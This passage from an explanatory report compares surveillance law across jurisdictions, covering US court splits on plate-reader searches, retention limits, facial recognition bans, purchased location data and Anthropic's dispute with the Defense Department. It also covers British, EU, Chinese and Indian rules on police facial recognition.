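It is unclear whether any warrant can authorise a reverse search. The government argues that it needs probable cause only to believe that a company's database contains evidence. Its opponents argue that police need a reason to suspect each person whose data they get, which is impossible when they don't yet know whom they are looking for. In August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi took the stricter view and ruled that mast data requests are always unconstitutional, even with a warrant. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's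 *Signal Lost* (2026), the decision binds no other court, and the judge acknowledged that it might thwart some investigations.

### Plate readers divide the courts

Plate readers fall between these precedents. They cover only cars on public roads, like Knotts's beeper, but they also cover everyone and let police check past movements, like phone records. Before *Chatrie*, nearly every court that had considered the matter allowed police to search the readings without a warrant, as Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia noted in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026).

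*United States v. Kyle* departed from the earlier cases. In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, looked up Melisa Kyle's car in Flock's national database because it had a California plate. He found 50 sightings in several states over about a month. He stopped her, asked about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Judge Sara Hill excluded the drugs as evidence on 1 October, according to Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*.

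Smalley reports that Alaniz had seen the car change lanes without signalling, but Jacob Sullum wrote in Reason magazine that Alaniz had not yet seen any violation when he typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the search. In either case, a missed signal would not explain why he needed a month of the driver's movements.

Hill accepted that plate readers give less detail than phone tracking. But phones also move through public places, she wrote, and the problem is that police can record anyone's whereabouts over a long period and use the information whenever convenient.

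Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected that reasoning in November, in the case of a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Lewis described a plate reading as a "snapshot" of a car on a public road and said Flock's system collects data only when someone drives past a camera. Sanders (2026) reported in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that Lewis also said he had to judge the system as it is now, not as it may become.

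The outcomes don't follow simply from how many records police had:

| Case | Records of the person | Period | A search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter*, 2018 | 101 phone locations a day | Seven days or more | Yes |
| *Chatrie*, 2026 | About 60 phone locations, at Google's usual rate | Two hours | Yes |
| *Martin*, Virginia, 2024 | 3 plate readings | 30 days | No |
| *Schmidt*, Norfolk, January 2026 | 2 to 3 plate readings a day | 21 days | No |
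| *Riley*, California, September 2026 | 4 photographs from each of two cities | Two kidnapping investigations | No |
| *Kyle*, Oklahoma, October 2026 | 50 or more plate readings | About a month | Yes |

The number of readings in *Kyle* is close to the number of locations in *Chatrie*. But Google's 60 points make a nearly continuous trail, whereas Kyle's car was recorded less than twice a day on average.

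Norfolk's cameras would hold 42 to 63 readings of each plaintiff's car at any time, about as many as Alaniz found. But Norfolk police had never looked up either plaintiff. Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington challenged the photographing and storage of everyone's movements, while Kyle challenged a search for hers. A court could, without contradiction, allow the cameras and require a warrant for a month of one driver's history.

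### The case for and against a warrant

Norfolk's best argument was that its cameras miss a lot. The city has 176 cameras in 75 clusters, and over 1,700 miles of road. On days when the cameras recorded a plaintiff's car more than once, the readings were on average 45 to 50 minutes and a few miles apart. Police couldn't tell where the car had stopped in between, or who was driving.

The cameras photographed the two cars about 475 and 325 times in four and a half months. Reporting on the lawsuit gave higher totals of 526 and 849. The plaintiffs said the lower totals left out partial readings, and the city said they included duplicates taken seconds apart. Davis concluded that the cameras might one day become too intrusive, but "not today". The plaintiffs have appealed to the court that ruled against Baltimore's planes.

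Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* makes a similar comparison with *Carpenter*, citing that case's 101 locations a day over 127 days. Comparing daily rates is fair, but the 127 days are misleading because the ruling covered any request for seven days or more. Flock's stronger point is that the *Carpenter* majority said it was not calling conventional cameras into question.

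In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, the law professor Tokson (2026) argues that recent federal and state cases indicate that plate readers are unconstitutional. His title overstates the case law, since *Riley* reached the opposite conclusion in September, as did Lewis two weeks after Tokson's article. But the argument about scale is serious. Plate readers record vehicles across wide areas at almost no cost per car, which removes the practical limit that Alito described in *Jones*. Andrew Ferguson of George Washington University told Smalley that Hill had seen the readers as a tracking system, not "a fancy camera that catches numbers and letters".

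Ferguson makes a broader argument in *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* (2025) about software that analyses a whole city's cameras. He argues that an officer watching a screen merely observes, while the software actively searches because it identifies each object by matching it with stored examples. That description is not quite accurate, because a trained neural network doesn't look through its training pictures each time it recognises a bicycle. The argument is much stronger when police search stored footage, since the software then does go through records of everyone who passed. Ferguson also argues from *Jones* and *Carpenter* that cheap long-term tracking by a citywide system is a search, and this argument doesn't depend on how the software recognises objects.

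Both sides of the dispute over plate readers can quote *Chatrie*. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because Location History follows people off the public roads, which plate readers can't do. But she also wrote that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds". That is hard to reconcile with judges deciding the question by counting how many times plate readers recorded the defendant. An officer who types in a plate doesn't know whether the database will return four readings or fifty.

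The count also depends on whose records a judge includes. Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn’t Enough* explains that the *Martin* decision relied on police having found only three photographs of the defendant's car. In a ruling excerpted in *N.D.Ohio*, a legal blog post, another federal judge noted that one query in the *Martin* case had returned 2,500 results, the system's maximum. A test that counts only the defendant's records leaves out the other drivers whose records the same search returned.

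Hill's approach therefore fits *Chatrie* better on how to define a search, while the Norfolk ruling is stronger on how incomplete the records are. Three facts will probably decide later cases:

- **Coverage.** A few cameras give snapshots, but a dense network can show a route. For an officer with access to the national search, the relevant network is more than 120,000 cameras, not the few dozen in one town.
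- **Length of history.** A month shows habits that an hour usually doesn't. Flock's planned seven-day default may therefore make its customers' searches easier to defend in court.
- **Stored or live data.** An alert about a stolen car reveals one place and starts from a reason to look for that car. A search of stored readings can cover anyone, and Hill's objection was to searches of that kind.

In *United States v. Sturdivant*, Judge Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio ruled for the police but called warrantless searches of plate databases a "close and difficult constitutional question". The appeals court above Lewis's may soon settle that question for Alabama. It heard a plate reader case in July, the law professor Orin Kerr wrote in *Reason*, but hadn't ruled by mid-September.

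### Retention limits and state plate laws

States can set limits without waiting for the courts. New Hampshire requires police to delete plate readings within three minutes unless they lead to an arrest or citation or match a wanted or missing person. Virginia lets police keep readings for 21 days and Georgia for 30 months. If cameras recorded an ordinary driver two to three times a day, as in Norfolk, police could look up almost nothing about that driver under New Hampshire's rule, 42 to 63 readings under Virginia's and roughly 1,800 to 2,700 under Georgia's. Live alerts for stolen cars would work in all three states. New Hampshire police mainly lose the ability to use readings to investigate crimes they learn about later, which is the use detectives value most.

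These retention limits are maximums, so police can delete readings sooner. A Georgia police department that uses Flock's current default deletes them after 30 days. Virginia's law lets Norfolk share readings only with other agencies in the state, but its 21-day limit doesn't stop police from keeping readings they have downloaded.

A judge can also exclude evidence under state law without deciding the constitutional question. An Oklahoma state court did so in September 2024 because state law restricted the use of plate readers, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Gann Highlights Suppression of License Plate Scanner Evidence by State Court* (2024). Challenges under state constitutions have been less successful. The day after the *Kyle* ruling, a California judge dismissed a suit that challenged San Jose's plate readers under the state's constitution, Sullum reported.

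### Biometric laws and facial recognition bans

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting face geometry or fingerprints. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one. The law doesn't cover government agencies or contractors doing government work, so it can't directly stop police from running face searches.

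United States law has limited some companies that supply surveillance tools to government agencies. In 2022, the face search company Clearview AI settled an Illinois lawsuit by agreeing not to sell access to most private companies nationwide, or to Illinois police for five years. The settlement did not prevent Clearview's later contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and Boston, Portland in Oregon and other cities followed. Police have found ways around such bans. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 the Post found that officers in New Orleans, which allowed only limited searches, had received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 facial recognition cameras. A ban works better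 if it also covers results that officers get from someone else, and if somebody checks that officers comply.

City bans don't bind federal agents, who can use Mobile Fortify in any of these places. In February 2026, Democrats in Congress introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would prohibit ICE and the border agency from using facial recognition but would not restrict local police.

Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams lets police continue to run face searches but restricts arrests based on them. This restriction does little for the privacy of people in the database, but it addresses how Williams came to be arrested. The city also agreed to train officers and to review cases since 2017 in which police had used a face search to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, unlike a police department's own policy, which the department can change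 at any time.

### Location data that agencies can buy

In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, police required companies to hand over data. Government agencies also buy location data from brokers, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether they need a warrant to do so. This legal gap exists partly because the relevant law dates from 1986. It restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but it doesn't cover most brokers, which get their data from apps and advertising companies.

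An agency can argue that buying records from a willing seller is different from ordering a company to hand them over, and that anyone else could have bought the same records. Opponents can argue that the information is as private as the records in *Chatrie*, since it comes from the same phones and can show who visited a clinic. *Chatrie* strengthens the second argument, because the majority rejected the idea that people give up their privacy by using ordinary apps, but it doesn't settle the question. Few people can challenge these purchases, because few learn that an agency bought their data.

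American intelligence officials acknowledged in a report released in 2023 that purchased data can reveal sensitive and intimate information about people, including some that once required a targeted search. FBI director Kash Patel told senators in March 2026 that the bureau buys commercially available data and considers this lawful. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for much of this data, but the Senate didn't pass it. In 2025 Montana became the first state to require its own police to get a court order for such data.

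### Towns that cancel their cameras

Local councils can also cancel plate reader contracts or decline to renew them. Tokson counts more than 80 cities that have done so, across all suppliers and since the backlash against the cameras began. Crow's Nest, citing TechCrunch, counts at least ten local governments, but that figure covers only Flock and only the months since the summer of 2026, and it includes places that merely restricted the cameras. Even if all 80 cities had been Flock customers, they would make up about one in 90 of the company's 7,000 police customers.

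Some decisions involve only a few devices, as when Edgewood, Kentucky, voted unanimously in November to remove four. In Massachusetts, Haverhill cancelled its contract the same week New Bedford said it would not renew. Cities that end a contract also have to switch the cameras off. Police in Excelsior Springs, Missouri, disclosed that cameras covered with bags had still captured drivers' data.

Milford, Connecticut, chose regulation instead. Its Board of Alders, the city's elected council, voted unanimously to require approval before surveillance expands. The city keeps any benefit from its existing equipment but must make a public decision about the next purchase. Unless the board also examines searches and sharing settings, this approach protects less against misuse of the existing equipment than cancellation would.

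### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Suppliers can also set limits through their terms of sale. The most prominent test came in February 2026, when the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its Claude AI models. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement on 26 February that the company supported lawful foreign intelligence work but that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. His main legal point was that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them automatically into a picture of anyone's life.

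The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The principle behind this is reasonable, because elected governments, not their suppliers, normally decide what the law allows, and a military that depends on a product needs to know it will be available.

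If both statements were sincere, the two sides were using different definitions. Parnell's assurance covered surveillance that is already illegal. Amodei was also worried about analysis of bought data, which the government considers legal, so a contract for "all lawful purposes" would not have ruled it out.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law.

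OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. After criticism, it announced added wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. That wording goes further than any federal statute on purchased data. But a contract binds only its parties, and they can change it without a public vote. If an agency breached it by analysing a person's movements, that person would probably have no right to sue.

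## Limits in Britain, the European Union and Asia

American courts first have to decide whether tracking someone counts as a search. The equivalent question has been easier for British courts, because police accept that live facial recognition interferes with the right to respect for private life. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects this right but allows interference that is "in accordance with the law", which requires published rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The interference must also be proportionate, meaning that its benefits justify the intrusion.

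### What South Wales Police got wrong

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near police facial recognition cameras in Cardiff twice, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist. South Wales Police had used the system about 50 times and scanned perhaps 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales Press Summary* (2020).

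In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled unanimously that the police force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. One document allowed watchlists to include suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges accepted the first three categories as objective but said the fourth could cover anyone of interest to the police. They also found no clear criteria for choosing locations. Data protection law and the national code for surveillance cameras didn't fill these gaps.

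The more intrusive a police power is, the more precise the rules for it must be. The judges rejected the force's comparison of its cameras to ordinary photography, which needs few rules. They reasoned that the software automatically processed sensitive data about large numbers of people, nearly all of whom were of no interest to the police. They considered this processing less intrusive than keeping the DNA and fingerprints of people without convictions, but more intrusive than keeping ordinary police notes about a protester.

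The force broke two other duties. Its data protection assessment wrongly assumed that the cameras didn't infringe Article 8. It also hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as the public sector equality duty required. The judges found this second breach without clear evidence that the software was biased.

Bridges lost on proportionality because the judges found that the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor. They also held that the effect on him did not carry more weight just because many other people had experienced it. A person scanned for a fraction of a second will therefore find it hard to win on proportionality, however many others the cameras scan.

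After the ruling, police could continue using live facial recognition if they wrote clearer rules for themselves, because a force's own published policy can count as "law" for Article 8.

### Shaun Thompson and the London policy

In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's software matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother. Officers stopped him near London Bridge, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints, according to the High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). William Page of Birmingham Law School wrote on the media law blog Inforrm that the brother was on bail, suspected of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson himself. Brothers are hard to tell apart, both for the software and for the officer who checks its alert.

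Thompson went to court with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who said she had avoided protests where police used the technology. They challenged only the policy that the Met adopted in September 2024, seven months after the stop, so the case did not decide whether officers had treated Thompson lawfully. That policy permits live facial recognition in three situations:

- at crime hotspots, or places where missing people are likely to be;
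- to protect major events and important infrastructure;
- where specific intelligence indicates that someone eligible for the watchlist is likely to be present.

The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. For crime hotspots, the policy limits the watchlist to five categories of people, based on types of offence or court orders. Police find the hotspots by dividing London into hexagons and scoring each one on three years of crime data. A hexagon qualifies if it is in the top quarter for its command unit, the local policing area. Officers can also use "operational experience", which the claimants considered too vague. The judges took it to mean the force's collective knowledge, used alongside crime data, and called this "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of an individual officer. Senior officers must authorise each deployment after considering whether it is proportionate, including whether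 it might deter lawful protest.

The hotspot rule is clear, but it covers a large area. About a quarter of the hexagons in every command unit qualify, however safe the unit is, and the same number would qualify if crime halved across London. If the hexagons are equal in size, that is roughly 390 of London's 1,570 square kilometres. The judges held that a power can be broad as long as clear rules and safeguards prevent arbitrary use, so they refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covered. This was reasonable for the question they had to answer, but it makes the ruling weak support for the idea that police should use the cameras so widely.

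### What the High Court left open

The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the public sector equality duty, and they did not challenge deployments at major events. Page called the unused equality duty argument a "missed opportunity", given concerns that police use the cameras more in areas with large ethnic minority populations. According to *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, by the law firm CMS, the judges indicated that a discrimination challenge with proper evidence might succeed. Figures such as the high share of Black people among London's false alerts would be more relevant in such a case.

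The judges also declined to consider how far the policy could apply to permanent cameras, calling this "speculation", although the police had just finished their trial of fixed cameras in Croydon. The policy mainly covers mobile deployments, and Page argues that the police must amend it as permanent cameras spread. The Met has since planned more, so the question will probably return. The judges weren't persuaded that the technology had become much more intrusive since *Bridges*. That may be true of a single scan, but police now scan far more faces. The Met scans as many in two months as South Wales Police did in its first 50 deployments.

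Thompson has said he intends to appeal. For now, the ruling gives other forces a model for a lawful live facial recognition policy. Neither case covered retrospective face searches or handheld checks.

### Britain's planned law

The campaign group Big Brother Watch objected in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that facial recognition had spread without any specific legislation. Parliament has already set rules for police use of DNA and fingerprints, as the Home Office noted in its consultation paper of December 2025. The government announced on 4 November 2026 that it would legislate for facial recognition too.

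The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a statutory code for police, independent testing for bias and a new watchdog. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Shops and other businesses would have a separate code. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the law would cover other public bodies and similar technologies, and that the watchdog would take over the work of existing regulators.

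One proposed rule would let police use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people "could be present". This would hardly limit deployments in central London, where a wanted person could be present on almost any busy street. The Met's third permitted use is stricter because it requires specific intelligence that someone is likely to be there.

The Home Office also says that crime fell by 10.5 percent in Croydon during the trial of fixed cameras, compared with the year before, but it gives no figure for a similar area without them.

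William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometrics and public cameras, welcomed the plan but found that it lacked important details. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, how the code for businesses would be enforced, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. When he wrote on 17 November, the government had not yet introduced its Police Reform Bill in Parliament. The bill would apply to England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

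### The European Union's ban and its exceptions

The EU, by contrast, started with a ban and then listed exceptions. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(h) of its Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible places. The ban covers live facial recognition and systems that identify people live by their gait or other physical features. It doesn't cover systems that only check whether people are who they say they are. Software that follows an unnamed person by their clothes is probably also outside the ban, since it doesn't establish who they are.

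Police can use live identification if it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 listed types of serious crime, if the maximum sentence for the offence is at least four years.

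These exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law to use them, and a country can allow fewer. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and limit each use by time, place and the people sought. A judge or independent administrative authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

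Police must report each use to the national data protection authority and the authority that enforces the Act. Breaking the ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. But each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

The EU's AI Act doesn't cover national security, and its ban on police use of live facial recognition doesn't apply to shops that run watchlists for their own use. Shops still have to follow data protection law. Spain's regulator used that law in 2021 to fine the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million over live facial recognition in its stores.

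### One stabbing, two kinds of search

Suppose a man stabs a passenger at a railway station and escapes, but police have a clear video still of him. If the country's law allows all the exceptions, police could ask a judge to let them search for him live at the city's stations for two days, because grievous bodily injury is one of the listed crimes. If he seems about to leave the city, they could start the search at once and apply for permission within 24 hours.

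They could also compare the still with stored custody photographs. Under the Act, this first attempt to identify a suspect needs no approval if it is based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. If the search gives them a name and they then want to look for the suspect's face in three weeks of recordings from the stations, the Act requires approval beforehand or within 48 hours.

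| | Live search | Search of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | One of 16 listed types, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any crime |
| Specific national law | Required | Not required by the Act |
| Approval | Beforehand, or requested within 24 hours in an emergency | Beforehand or within 48 hours, except to identify a suspect for the first time |
| Rules apply from | February 2025 | December 2027 |

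If the man had stolen a phone without violence, police couldn't have searched for him live, but they could still have searched the recordings.

The lighter rules for recordings are hard to justify on privacy grounds alone. A two-day live search could show where the suspect is now, while three weeks of recordings could show where he goes every day. Live searches carry one additional risk, because a false alert can lead officers to stop the wrong person within seconds. That is a reason for strict rules on live searches, but it doesn't make searching through weeks of someone's movements less intrusive.

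Police can't avoid the ban by adding a short delay to a live system. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 suggest that a delay is significant once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. On a busy street, that could take only a minute or two. Police could therefore search very recent footage under the lighter rules, although the Act prohibits untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

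### Postponed duties and uneven enforcement

The 2026 changes to the AI Act left the ban on live identification in force but postponed most duties for high-risk systems in areas such as policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponed duties include the approval rule for searches of recordings. Until then, police still have to follow a 2016 EU directive that allows them to process biometric data only when strictly necessary but doesn't require a judge's approval for each search.

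The German state of Hesse was early to use the exceptions. In July 2025, its police began live facial recognition around Frankfurt's main railway station to look for missing people, victims of crimes such as trafficking, and people who posed a terrorist threat. Sweden's government has prepared legislation to let police use the exceptions. Special arrangements under the EU treaties exempt Ireland and Denmark from the ban for at least some police work.

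In March 2025, Hungary extended police facial recognition to minor offences, including attendance at a banned Pride march. Attending a march is far from the serious crimes listed in the Act, but the Act's ban would apply only if the identification was live, and Hungarian police normally sent images to a forensic institute for comparison. More than 100,000 people are thought to have attended Budapest Pride that June. Police later said they would not penalise them, so the dispute ended without a test of whether the system was legal.

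The ban has had its clearest effect so far at Prague airport. Czech police had used live facial recognition there since 2018 and switched it off in August 2025, according to the Czech digital rights group IuRe. The country had no law that allowed the exceptions to the ban. There seem to be no publicly known fines against police forces for breaking the ban.

*Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, advised Britain not to copy the EU's safeguards, calling them "at best vague and at worst circumventable". The criticism is fair for the rules on recorded footage and for terms such as "significant delay", but too harsh on the ban on live scanning, which prevents many of the routine searches that British police make. A Dutch or Italian force, for example, could not legally scan a shopping street for everyone wanted by the courts.

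### China's rules for facial recognition

China's measures on facial recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The measures apply to most organisations that use the technology to process people's faces in mainland China, but exclude research and the training of algorithms. Hong Kong's expanding police camera network comes under the city's own privacy law.

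An organisation must have a specific purpose and a sufficient need for facial recognition. It must explain how it will use the data, assess the risks and, where it relies on consent, get consent specifically for face data. It can't make facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would achieve the same purpose. Organisations that store face data on 100,000 people or more must register with the authorities.

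In 2019 the law professor Guo Bing sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou after it began requiring annual pass holders to enter by face recognition. A court eventually ordered the park to delete his face data. The new measures would also require the park to offer a way to enter without face recognition.

The measures give people much less protection from the state. Organisations can install facial recognition in public places if it is necessary for public security and they put up clear signs, but not in private areas such as hotel rooms and toilets. Under China's data protection law, state bodies don't need consent to use data for their legal duties, and they don't have to notify people if secrecy is required or if doing so would obstruct their work. Police can therefore cite public security to track a suspect, or someone they regard as a political threat, without an independent judge's approval.

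The internet regulator and the police are among the bodies that enforce the rules. Companies face fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual turnover for serious breaches of the data protection law. When a state body breaks that law, a higher authority can order it to correct the problem and discipline the officials responsible. This may deter careless officials, but it is unlikely to restrain surveillance that their superiors want.

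A separate regulation on public security cameras, in force since April 2025, generally requires operators to keep footage for at least 30 days. After that, they must delete it once it has served its purpose, unless another law requires them to keep it longer. The minimum ensures that police have footage to search, whereas Western retention limits usually set a maximum.

### The protest cases in India

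India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017. Under that ruling, state intrusions on privacy need a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. The courts are the main possible limit on police facial recognition, because no Indian law specifically regulates it and the country's 2023 data protection act contains broad exemptions for investigating crime and protecting public order.

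India's Supreme Court now has to consider facial recognition at protests. In June 2026, thousands of students and others gathered at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's best-known protest site, after someone leaked the questions for the national medical entrance exam. The protest lasted 36 days. AA Rahim, an opposition member of parliament, then asked the court to declare the police surveillance there unconstitutional, according to The News Minute's *Kerala MP moves SC over Delhi Police's facial recognition surveillance*.

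Rahim alleges that police filmed protesters with drones, body cameras and personal phones, and used facial recognition from a surveillance vehicle and smart glasses. He also says they fingerprinted protesters without arresting them and checked the prints against a national database. He wants the court to prohibit biometric surveillance at peaceful assemblies until Parliament authorises it by law, and to order police to delete data on people with no link to a serious offence.

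A Supreme Court petition against Delhi Police's use of facial recognition says that police treat a similarity score of 80 percent as a match, though such a score is not a probability. It also says that Delhi Police confirmed they had done no privacy impact assessment (The Pioneer, *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest*, 2026).

The government's lawyer told the court on 18 August that facial recognition "only captures hardened criminals" and that officers investigate a match before acting on it. Menaka Guruswamy, who represents Rahim, replied that police collect everyone's pictures. Both remarks are from Live Law's running account of the hearing, *Pleas Against Police Action During CJP Student Protests* (2026). Even if the database contains only serious offenders, the software has to measure everyone's face to find them. The government's description also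 seems hard to reconcile with what its side said at an earlier hearing. When a lawyer said police had identified all the protesters through facial recognition, the government's side answered that "it was not just facial recognition but social media" and other sources, according to Live Law's *Student Protest Violence Live Updates From Supreme Court Hearing* (2026).

The court agreed in August to hear Rahim's petition together with earlier ones. On 3 November it issued notice, formally asking the authorities to respond, on what appears to be a separate challenge to facial surveillance at designated protest sites. Jain (2026) reported in *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?* that Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked what privacy people can reasonably expect in a public place. The court has not yet decided whether the surveillance was legal.

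### The same camera under different rules

The practical differences are easiest to see in cases where the technology is the same:

| Use | European Union | England and Wales | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police scan a shopping street for people wanted for ordinary theft | Prohibited | Possible under a clear published policy | Possible for public security |
| Police scan a peaceful march | Only for a listed exception, normally with prior independent approval | Possible under a clear policy; London officers must consider the effect on protest | Possible for public security |
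| A gym admits members only by face recognition | Outside the police ban, but usually hard to justify under data protection law | Usually hard to justify under data protection law | Gym must offer another method if one would work |

In the EU, a judge can stop a live search before it begins, whereas in London a senior police officer approves the deployment and a court may later review the policy behind it. Thompson waited 26 months from his stop to the ruling, and the court considered only the policy adopted after the stop. The British approach, however, lets police find many more wanted people, including some sought for serious crimes that are not on the EU's list. The London case didn't address proportionality, so it left open whether this benefit justifies scanning millions of bystanders.

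Prior approval also works only if judges sometimes refuse. EU countries have to report each year on their use of live identification, and those reports will be much more informative if they include the number of refusals. China's consumer rules could help people who don't want to show their face to enter a gym or a block of flats, and Britain's planned code for businesses might do something similar, but neither would do much to protect protesters from the police.
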